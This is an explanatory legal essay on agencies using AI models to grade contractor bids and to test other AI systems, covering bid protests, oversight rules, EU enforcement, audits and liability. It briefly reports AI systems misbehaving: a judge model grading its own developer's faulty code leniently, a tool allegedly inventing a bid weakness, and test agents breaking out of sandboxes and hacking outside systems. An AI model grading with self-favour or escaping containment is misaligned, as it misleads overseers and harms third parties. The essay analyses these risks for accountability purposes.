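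An official can question a language model too, but its answer may not reflect the real basis for its verdict. PubKGroup's *The Government Is Evaluating Bids with LLMs* makes this point about the written reasoning of AI models, and concludes that this reasoning probably cannot replace an official's own. However, an agency can test a model in a way that it cannot test a person, by changing one fact in a proposal and running the model again to see whether the rating changes. It can do this without help from the vendor.

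George Mason University's *AI in Government Source Selection* argues for assisted evaluation. When twenty companies each submit several hundred pages, software could find missing documents, sort the text by criterion and flag contradictions, leaving people more time for judgment. It advises agencies to begin with such tasks and leave ratings and tradeoffs to people. Even these tasks carry some risk, because a summary may omit the feature that made one proposal better.

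The two positions are close on what the law allows. They differ more on whether busy staff will follow the law, since Tillipman expects that deadlines and automation bias will lead staff to replace human assessment with AI instead of using AI to support it.

### What bid protests have decided

According to Timm's *Disclosure for thee but not for me*, no bid protest had produced a ruling on the merits about AI evaluation by July 2026. Two protests came near the question.

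In GAO's *Salient CRGT, Inc* (2026), Salient alleged that a Defense Department agency had used AI instead of its own evaluators to assess bids for cloud computing services. The agency attested that "human evaluators" had done the work. Salient did not respond to that statement, so GAO treated the allegation as abandoned and did not decide whether an AI evaluation would have been lawful.

GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (2026) concerned a contract worth about $450 million at an Army missile range. The Army conceded that it had wrongly recorded a weakness in TRAX's proposal, but GAO denied TRAX's protest because the official who chose the winner had not relied on that weakness. TRAX then sued. According to Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026), the company claims that an AI tool invented the weakness and that nobody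 checked it. The claim is unproven, and the Army declined to comment.

To win, a protester has to show that it would have had a substantial chance of the contract without the error. In the example of systems A and B, B's developer would have a good argument, because B was the better system and the judge model's errors reversed the ranking. If A had led by 15 points, the same errors would probably not have mattered.

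A protester may not need to prove that AI caused a mistake. SmallGovCon's *GAO Sustains Protest Due to Agency's Inadequate Documentation and Unequal Evaluation* describes a 2026 case in which the Defense Intelligence Agency marked down a company's oral presentation for mentioning an outdated network, although the recording contained no such reference. The case did not involve AI, but the error resembles one that a language model might make. GAO upheld the protest and warned that an agency without documents "bears the risk that its determinations will be considered unsupported". An agency therefore gains little by concealing its AI tool if it cannot support the result in some other way.

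Some rulings mention AI but do not address its use in grading bids. In a 2026 protest by a company called TechGlobal, for example, GAO considered an award to a competitor that had offered to use Google's Gemini in its work.

### From judging proposals to judging AI systems

These protests all concern the evaluation of contractors' proposals, whereas an AI that tests another AI measures how a product behaves. The duty to give reasons should still apply in full, because the APA standard covers the agency's decision whatever evidence it used. The FAR's requirement of independent judgment also applies when the agency considers the test results in awarding a negotiated contract. Test results will often be part of the file, since a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-22, directs agencies to test proposed AI systems as far as practicable.

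Tillipman's worry about opaque tools applies less well here, and cases about computer models are a closer match. In *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. EPA* (1983), a federal appeals court accepted that an agency may rely on a predictive model if it explains the model's assumptions and methods and can defend them when someone challenges the model. By that reasoning, an agency would not need to know how a judge model reaches each verdict. It could show how often the verdicts are wrong by comparing them with human grades of the same answers.

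A public body can rarely use that defence for a tool that rates a company's management plan, because nobody has a set of plans with known correct ratings. AI evaluation of AI may therefore be easier to defend than AI evaluation of proposals, at least for tests with clear answers. The advantage mostly disappears for qualities such as tact, on which experts disagree.

Purchasing rules on conflicts of interest could cause more trouble when the judge and the product are both AI. In its TRAX decision, GAO explains that a contractor has a conflict of interest if its work includes evaluating its own products or a competitor's. An agency that used an OpenAI model to grade products from OpenAI and its competitors would have a similar problem. The rule may not strictly apply, because OpenAI would be supplying software rather than advice. GAO also requires "hard facts" rather than mere suspicion, but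 Pombal and colleagues' finding that GPT-5 was lenient towards its own faulty programs is the kind of fact a protester could use.

Agencies must also evaluate bids by the criteria they published. National Law Review's *Shadow AI in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (2026) predicts bid protests over AI tools that add criteria. A judge model that scores answers higher for having headings adds a criterion if the published ones don't mention formatting.

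### Approving a system for public service

Suppose an agency builds a chatbot that tells people which benefits they can claim, and a judge model grades 10,000 of its answers before launch. No company has lost a competition, so nobody can file a bid protest. Courts generally review only "final agency action" under the Administrative Procedure Act, and the government could argue that launching software is an internal matter. A challenge might come only after the chatbot had harmed someone, with the test record as evidence.

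Before that point, the main control is the budget office's guidance, memorandum M-25-21. It defines AI as high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies must apply minimum safeguards to such AI. Timm mentions independent review, continuing monitoring and operator training.

An agency should apply the definition to the judge model as well as the chatbot. If officials launch the chatbot because the judge passed it, the judge's output looks like a principal basis for a decision that affects people's benefits. The agency could convincingly reply that staff reviewed the scores only if the staff had enough information to reach a different conclusion and were free to delay the launch.

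Agencies seem to use the high-impact label sparingly. Timm counted more than 50 AI uses related to procurement or administration in the 2026 inventories of civilian agencies, and only one had the label. In June, the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs criticised the department for treating AI chat tools like search engines. Timm, who represents contractors, says there is "no doubt" that using generative AI to evaluate bids is high-impact. This is probably right for a tool that ranks bidders, but less clear for one that only summarises their proposals. Agencies could also argue that losing a contract does not affect "rights or safety".

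The memoranda do not cover the Defense Department, according to Timm, although defence agencies sometimes disclose their AI use anyway. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* quotes a government solicitation promising that officials "will not delegate decision-making authority to any AI tool", and asks how a losing bidder could tell whether a person or a chatbot had rejected its proposal. The promise means little without a record showing which of them made the decision.

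### Acting against a developer

An agency needs its strongest evidence when it restricts a company's product. Testing of new models in the United States is voluntary, but the results can have consequences. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Executive Order 14409 has the director of the National Security Agency set a classified threshold for hacking ability and decide which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to those models before trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive them.

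The paper objects that nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI developers for money, assess the tests independently while government agencies keep the final decision. No public information indicates whether AI grades these classified tests. If it does, the case for outside assessors is stronger, because a judge model can make the same mistake on every model it grades.

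Two court rulings on the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, neither of which concerned a test run by AI, show how much may depend on the law that the government invokes. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a California judge called the Pentagon's action unlawful retaliation and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. But Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* describes an appeals court decision that backed the company's removal from the department's supply chain, based on a broad reading of a supply chain security law. A court might therefore let officials rely on a weak AI evaluation under a statute that gives them wide discretion, but not under one that makes them prove a danger.

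### Whether an automated output is a decision

If an evaluation agent issues its own verdict, that verdict may not legally count as a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian tax officer entered details into a computer template. The resulting letter told Pintarich that paying about A$839,000 by a set date would clear a tax debt, including interest. Pintarich paid, but the tax office later said that the letter was a mistake and that interest was still due.

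Two of the three Federal Court judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion, and that no officer had decided to waive the interest. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal concept of a decision must adapt to the way agencies use technology.

Suppose an evaluation agent emails a developer to say that its model has passed and may go into public service. On the majority's reasoning, the developer might have no approval to rely on. If the email said the model had failed, the ban might also have no legal force, but the developer could struggle to challenge it under a law that covers only "decisions". Parliament can remove the doubt by statute, as Australia's Migration Act does by treating certain computer decisions as the minister's own.

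The European Union's highest court reached a different result under data protection law in *SCHUFA* (2023), holding that a credit score was itself an automated decision when lenders relied heavily on it. Data protection law protects individuals, so it would not help an AI developer, but a person whose benefits depended on an automated score might be able to use it.

### The European Commission's powers

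Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind most chatbots. Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate a model when the provider's documents don't settle whether it complies, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

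The Act requires these experts to be competent and independent of AI providers, but does not say whether they may use AI. An expert could presumably use a judge model as a tool, but the company under investigation would have an obvious objection if it or a competitor had built the model.

The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can require measures to reduce a systemic risk on the basis of an evaluation only if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A judge model's score might meet that standard if experts had checked it against human grades and it came with transcripts of the dangerous behaviour, but a raw score alone probably would not.

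Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as some tools for recruitment or for deciding who gets public benefits, and mentions automation bias. A model that tests other models is not on the list of high-risk uses, so the rule would not apply to it. General EU law protects the tested model's provider better, because it gives the provider a right to be heard and obliges the Commission to state its reasons.

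### The reported investigations and the research exemption

The Commission may soon test these powers. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, published by The Next Web in October 2026, says the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month, after both companies' agents had hacked other systems during tests.

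Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover such tests. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing outside a laboratory or simulated environment. The companies could say that they had planned a simulation and that the escape was an accident. The Commission could reply that an agent breaking into a real company's computers is no longer in a simulation, whatever its developer intended.

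The definition's wording seems to favour the companies when a model is unreleased, because it describes a test that someone sets out to run. It helps them much less if the model was already on sale. Nothing in the reports suggests that the Commission would use AI to evaluate the models.

### Required audits and whether an AI could be the auditor

Illinois will require large developers of advanced AI to have an independent audit every year from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) calls this the first such requirement in any state. News From The States (2026) reports in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* that California and dozens of countries also want mandatory audits.

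A language model cannot sign a contract or answer a regulator's questions under oath, so the legally responsible auditor will almost certainly have to be a person or a firm. The firm could still use AI for much of the work unless the law forbids it, but it would have to decide how much of the result it could honestly vouch for. The AI auditor in *AuditBench* often missed planted flaws even with its best tools, so a clean result from a similar audit would be weak evidence that a model had no hidden flaws.

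Independence is another difficulty. A firm that used Claude to audit Anthropic might have no financial tie to the company, but Anthropic would control the firm's main instrument. Using models from several developers and having people check a sample of the transcripts would reduce this problem.

### Disclosure and the lawsuit over American testing

Outsiders can check an evaluation only if they can see how it works. The White House has described its voluntary testing framework in general terms but has not published it. On 1 September 2026, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four government bodies under the Freedom of Information Act for records about the framework. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's complaint that the public does not know what the framework contains, which companies take part or what legal authority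 supports it.

The government first responded with 132 pages of records, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On 30 October, the government said it would withhold all 30 records it had found in response, totalling 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that it did so despite an agreement reached in September.

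The government provided an index of the withheld records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the index lists a seven-page framework dated 31 July and 28 messages to AI companies about which partners could have early access. The government pointed to a draft executive order from May as the framework's legal authority. Its grounds for withholding the records included national security, confidential business information and legal privilege. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether those grounds were valid.

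The government may have good reasons to keep some of this secret, since publishing a hacking test could help attackers and contaminate later evaluations. These reasons are weaker for withholding the framework's legal basis or whether AI graded the results.

Freedom of information law also has little effect on what an agency must show in court. A developer that challenges a decision can usually ask the court to examine the agency's record, in private if necessary. GAO already handles secrets in a similar way. In the Salient case, a protective order covered the full decision, and GAO published a redacted version. An agency could let a developer's outside lawyers and technical experts see the test questions and transcripts on the same terms.

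### The record an agency needs

An agency can disclose only the records it has kept, so it should decide what to save before the evaluation begins. Its contract with the supplier of the evaluation tool should guarantee the agency access to the logs.

| What to keep | What it lets a reviewer check |
|---|---|
| Exact versions and settings of the judge model, the evaluation agent, the system under test and the test software | Whether the agency tested the system it bought or approved, and whether someone could repeat the test |
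| Every prompt and rubric, including earlier drafts | Whether the criteria matched the published ones, and whether staff changed them after seeing the scores |
| Full transcripts and verdicts, including failed and discarded runs | Whether the evidence supports each verdict |
| Validation results, with human grades and separate error rates for each system | Whether the judge favoured one system, and whether the difference is larger than the error |
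| A log of the AI findings that staff accepted, changed or rejected | Whether human review was real |
| The signed reasons of a named official | Who decided, and why |

Saving the outputs matters even if the agency has recorded the exact model version, because the developer may retire that version before a case reaches court. National Law Review predicts disputes over agencies that fail to preserve prompts and AI-generated summaries.

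The official's reasons can be short. In the example of systems A and B, they might read: "The AI judge scored A two points higher than B. Our staff graded 600 answers from each system and found that the judge had scored A too high and B too low. After correction, B leads by about three points. The two cost the same, so I choose B." A court could follow that explanation and check each step against the file, and the developer of A could see what it would have to disprove.

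## Who is liable for a wrong evaluation or for harm done during a test

A well-documented decision may survive in court, but that doesn't compensate anyone harmed by a wrong evaluation. Liability depends on the kind of harm. An evaluation can pass an unsafe system that then injures someone, or fail a sound system whose developer then loses business. The test itself can also harm an outsider, as nearly happened in AISI's cyber tests in July. No court appears to have ruled on liability for any of these harms where an AI system did the evaluating, so the closest guidance comes from cases about vaccines, breast implants and loudspeakers.

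### Three harms and four possible defendants

The table shows roughly what a claimant would have to prove in the United States, where much of the law varies by state.

| Possible defendant | Unsafe system passes and injures someone | Sound system fails and its developer loses business | Test damages an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public agency | An employee's negligence in a task that left no room for policy judgment | Damages are unlikely, but a court may set the decision aside | An employee's negligence in running or containing the test |
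| Contractor that ran the evaluation | A duty to protect users, and a careless test | A false statement made knowingly or recklessly, or a breach of contract | Careless containment or supervision |
| Maker of the evaluation agent | A defect in the agent that led to the wrong result | A broken promise, if the developer was its customer | A defect or missing safeguard |
| Developer of the system under test | A defect in the system, or carelessness in making it | None, because the developer is the victim | A defect, or failure to warn the evaluator of a known danger |

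The claimant must also prove that the mistake caused the loss. If an agency would have launched the system whatever the test found, the careless test did not cause the loss.

### When the US government has to pay

The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for a government employee's negligence if a private person would be liable for the same conduct. An AI evaluation agent is not an employee, and the Act does not cover negligence by contractors. A claimant therefore has to find a mistake by agency staff, such as relying on a judge model that nobody had checked.

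The Act also has a "discretionary function" exception, which protects some official choices even when officials abuse their discretion. The leading case on its limits is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988). In 1979 a two-month-old baby caught polio from an oral vaccine and was left almost completely paralysed. His family alleged that one federal body had licensed the vaccine without the required test data and that another had knowingly released an unsafe batch.

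Under the Court's test, the exception applies only if the employee had a choice and that choice involved public policy. An employee has no choice when a statute, regulation or policy prescribes what to do. The family could go ahead with its case because the licensing rules did not let officials skip the test data. In an earlier case, aviation officials had chosen to spot-check aircraft for compliance. Crash victims could not sue over that decision because it was a policy choice about safety and limited resources.

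The same reasoning would probably apply to AI evaluation as follows.

| What the agency did | Would the exception protect it? |
|---|---|
| Chose which systems to test, or chose judge models over human graders | Probably, if no rule forbade it |
| Skipped human validation that a binding policy required | No |
| Approved a system that scored below a mandatory pass mark | No |
| Did the required check but reached the wrong answer | Only if the check involved policy judgment |

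The Court left it to the trial court to decide whether the evaluation in Berkovitz's case called for a policy judgment. That would often be hard to decide for AI too. An evaluator can establish as a matter of fact that a chatbot gets 95% of answers right, but deciding whether it is safe enough to launch may take a policy judgment.

These rules give agencies a reason to keep their testing duties vague. The government would keep its protection if an agency ignored NIST's draft guidance, because the guidance is voluntary. If an agency requires its staff to check every judge model against human grades, its decisions become easier to defend, but victims can avoid the exception if staff skip the check.

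The Act separately excludes claims arising from misrepresentation, defamation and interference with contracts. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), a family had bought a house after a careless federal appraisal, and the Supreme Court held that the misrepresentation exclusion barred their claim. If an agency wrongly failed a developer's model, the developer would face similar obstacles to recovering lost profits. In *Block v. Neal* (1983), however, the Court held that the exclusion did not bar a homeowner's claim over careless government supervision of building work. Someone injured by an unsafe system could likewise argue that the agency was careless in testing the system, not only in describing it.

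### Contractors and government instructions

A government contractor has a defence, known as *Yearsley* after a 1940 case, if it did what the government lawfully told it to do. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *The GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal* (2026) that this is a defence to liability, not immunity from being sued, so a contractor that loses the argument early must wait until the trial court has finished before it can appeal. GEO ran an immigration detention centre and allegedly paid detainees $1 a day for work. The trial court rejected its defence because the immigration agency had not explicitly required the policies at issue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Justices Nix Fast Appeal in GEO $1-Per-Day Forced Labor Case*.

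Two months later, in *Hencely v. Fluor Corporation* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court limited a related defence for military contractors. A Taliban operative who worked for Fluor had carried out a suicide bombing at an airfield in Afghanistan, and a disabled soldier accused the company of supervising the bomber carelessly. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Hencely v. Fluor Corp., et al* explains that the defence applies only where the government directed the contractor to do the very thing that led to the claim.

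A contractor that a government agency told only to "evaluate this model" would have little protection if it left an agent unsupervised and the agent broke into a company's server. It would have a better defence if the agency had ordered it to use a particular judge model and skip human grading. But that order might also count as a policy choice that protects the agency, in which case the victim could not recover damages from either. Law360's *How Justices' GEO Ruling Resets Gov't Contractor Litigation* (2026) predicts that the GEO decision will change how contractors price risk, and detailed instructions are an obvious way to reduce that risk.

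### Damage to an outsider

An outsider harmed by a test first has to find out whose agent caused the damage. Taylor (2026) notes in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that Hugging Face detected and contained an intrusion five days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to one of OpenAI's own tests.

If the agent belonged to an American agency, the discretionary-function exception could again decide the case. Giving agents internet access to make a test realistic looks like a policy choice, while forgetting a mandatory check of the sandbox does not. The Supreme Court drew a similar line in 1955, when it said the government had discretion over whether to operate a lighthouse but could be liable for failing to keep it working. The Tort Claims Act also excludes injuries suffered abroad, which is a serious gap because an agent can reach computers in any country.

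The developer of the tested model could argue that the evaluator had switched off the model's safeguards and taken charge of containment. The evaluator might reply that the developer had failed to warn it about the model's behaviour. Their contract can settle which of them pays in the end, but it does not bind an outsider who was harmed. The main US anti-hacking law allows some civil claims, but these generally require intentional access. It is unsettled whose intention would count if an agent escaped a test without being instructed to.

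### Auditors and the people who rely on them

In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender had relied on accountants' approval of an insolvent company's books. New York's highest court held that carelessness alone did not make the accountants liable to the lender, because otherwise one mistake could expose them to claims from almost anyone. Many states now allow somewhat more claims for negligent misrepresentation. In those states, an auditor who carelessly supplies false information for a business decision may be liable to its client and to a limited group it meant to inform, if they reasonably relied on the information and lost money.

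An agency that paid for an AI evaluation could have a claim against the auditor if the evaluation was wrong, but a member of the public who never saw the report probably would not. The agency's claim would be weaker if the auditor had disclosed in the report that nobody compared the judge model's grades with human grades, so auditors have a good reason to disclose such gaps.

Courts are more willing to protect people from physical injury. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher that had given them its Good Housekeeping seal of approval. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), a case about breast implants made with industrial silicone, the European Court of Justice ruled that the firm certifying them had no general duty to carry out surprise inspections but had to act on evidence that the implants might break the rules. National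 law decides whether victims can recover damages from such a firm. By the European court's reasoning, an auditor that ignored dangerous transcripts its own scanner had flagged would be in a weak legal position.

Developers have a harder time suing over a bad review. In *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984), a magazine inaccurately described the sound of Bose's loudspeakers. Bose lost because it had not proved that the magazine knew the description was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. An evaluator that published a wrong score could probably use the same defence, unless its staff knew how unreliable the judge model was.

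### The new EU rules on defective products

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable even if they were not careless. It treats software as a product, including AI systems used through the cloud. HLC's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* says the directive covers products put into circulation after 8 December 2026. Older products remain under the previous rules.

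Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, or loss of data that they do not use professionally. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. Financial loss on its own doesn't count. The directive would therefore not help a developer whose system wrongly failed a test, or a company whose servers an agent damaged. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service, so the directive may not cover many accidents with unreleased research models.

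The directive is much more useful to someone injured by a released system. An evaluator's failure to catch the flaw does not reduce what the developer owes the victim, and the developer cannot exclude its liability by contract. The developer may have a defence if the most advanced scientific knowledge accessible at the time could not have revealed the defect. This standard does not depend on what the developer knew, so a pass from a weak judge model would prove little if a better test would have found the flaw.

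The evaluation agent may itself count as a defective product. If a product is meant to prevent damage, as a smoke alarm is, a court deciding whether it is defective must consider whether it failed to do so. A safety-testing agent that misses a dangerous flaw has arguably failed in the same way. Its maker could reply that it sold a service or a report, and that the directive covers neither services as such nor information. No court has yet applied the new rules to this question.

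Once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant material, which could include test transcripts and a judge model's error rates. If the defendant fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The defendant can rebut either presumption.

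### National laws and the withdrawn AI liability directive

EU countries have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. An August update, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), listed three countries that had done so (Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania) and eight that had published bills. Germany, one of the eight, passed its law in October. Nicolas (2026) notes in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that courts still have to decide when software errors justify compensation.

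National differences could affect AI cases. Finland's draft omits the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Germany and at least eight other countries keep it. Denmark's draft lets courts order a defendant to compile existing information into a new document, such as a table of a judge model's errors. Finland's draft does not let courts require new material.

The directive on defective products leaves most financial losses to national law. An AI liability directive that the Commission proposed in 2022 would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output.

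The Commission withdrew that proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for a new liability law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants it to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, opposes more regulation and says the AI Act is enough.

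### A hypothetical case: the benefits chatbot

In a hypothetical case, a US federal agency buys a chatbot that tells people whether they qualify for a benefit, and hires a contractor to test it. The contractor uses an evaluation agent to ask the chatbot 2,000 questions, and its judge model passes 96% of the answers. Nobody compares the verdicts with human grades, and only 88% of the answers are correct. After the launch, the chatbot wrongly tells part-time workers that they don't qualify. As a result, 3,000 people don't apply and lose $1,200 each, or $3.6 million in total.

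Carelessness would be fairly easy to prove. Even if every answer the judge rejected was wrong, it passed 8 of every 12 wrong answers. A random sample of 200 would have contained about 24 wrong answers, including 16 that the judge had passed. Having two people each spend ten minutes on every answer in the sample would have taken 67 hours in total and cost about $4,000 at $60 an hour. American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. By that test, even a 1% chance of a $3.6 million loss would have justified spending $36,000, nine times the cost of the check.

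The workers could still lose against all four possible defendants.

The agency would argue that the loss came from wrong information, so the misrepresentation exclusion applies. This argument could succeed even if staff had broken a binding rule to validate the judge model. The workers might instead ask for the missed payments. But in *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), the Supreme Court refused to make the government pay a woman for the period before she applied for a benefit, even though an official had wrongly told her that she was ineligible. The workers could apply now, but any back payments would depend on the benefit's rules.

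The workers had no contract with the contractor, never saw its report, and lost only money. Courts rarely allow negligence claims in those circumstances. The agency could sue if its contract with the contractor had required a validated test. But it might recover little more than the cost of retesting and correcting claims, because it had saved $3.6 million in benefits.

The maker of the evaluation agent would have a strong defense if its instructions told users to check the judge's grades against human grades. If it had advertised that no human checks were necessary, the contractor might have a claim against it, subject to any liability cap in their contract. The workers probably would not, because American product liability law generally excludes purely financial losses.

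The same rule would protect the chatbot's developer from most of the workers' claims. The agency could claim that the chatbot did not meet the terms of the contract. But under a standard clause in many fixed-price federal purchases, the agency can undo its acceptance of a product only for hidden defects, fraud or mistakes serious enough to amount to fraud. A defect is not hidden if a reasonable inspection would have revealed it. Checking a sample of 200 answers would probably have revealed this one, so the agency could lose its claim because it skipped validation.

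The workers would probably bear most of the loss unless the agency or Congress chose to compensate them. They might do better against a private company. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered an airline to pay about C$812 to a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. In Germany, when an authority misadvises someone, a doctrine of social security law can put that person in the position they would have been in with correct advice. The new EU directive would not cover the missed payments, because they are purely financial losses.

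### Proposals for assigning responsibility

Accreditation would let a public body set minimum standards for evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to developers and collect fees to pay for the system, so developers could no longer choose a friendly auditor. But the fees would be opt-in, so a developer unhappy with the results might leave. The breast implant case also shows that official status does not guarantee good checks. Accreditation would be more useful if firms had to show how often their AI auditors find planted flaws.

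Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that leading AI companies would fund. Taylor objects that this would leave measurement inside the institutions being measured, and suggests that agencies instead use their buying power to require suppliers to state what tests checked, by what method and with how much uncertainty. This would give agencies specific promises to enforce, though only for systems they buy.

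Insurance could cover claims that an evaluator is too small to pay, and insurers might require validation. But evaluators who use the same judge model may all make the same mistake. Suppose each of 100 firms has a 1% chance a year of a $10 million claim. The average annual cost is $10 million. If the errors are independent, the insurer will almost never face more than five claims in a year. If the firms all fail together, it has a 1% chance each year of facing 100 claims, or $1 billion.

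An indemnity is a contractual promise to cover someone else's losses. It can place the cost on whoever controls the risk, but it is worth little if that party goes bankrupt. Federal agencies generally cannot offer unlimited indemnities, because the Antideficiency Act forbids them to commit money that Congress has not provided.

Requiring a named person to sign an evaluation would give that person a reason to question doubtful results. But a signatory without the time or authority to act on those doubts may just take the blame for other people's decisions. If the signatory is a federal employee, the signature would also do little to compensate victims of a mistake, since federal employees are generally immune from personal liability for negligence at work.

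Outside testers want protection because probing a model can break its developer's terms of use or even hacking laws. In 2024 Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test their systems in good faith. Such a promise would make independent testing easier, but broad legal immunity could protect evaluators who let a dangerous agent escape. A narrower law could protect testers from developers' claims over access while still allowing third parties to sue for damage. Such a law would be consistent with van Sparrentak's call for liability to cover testing.
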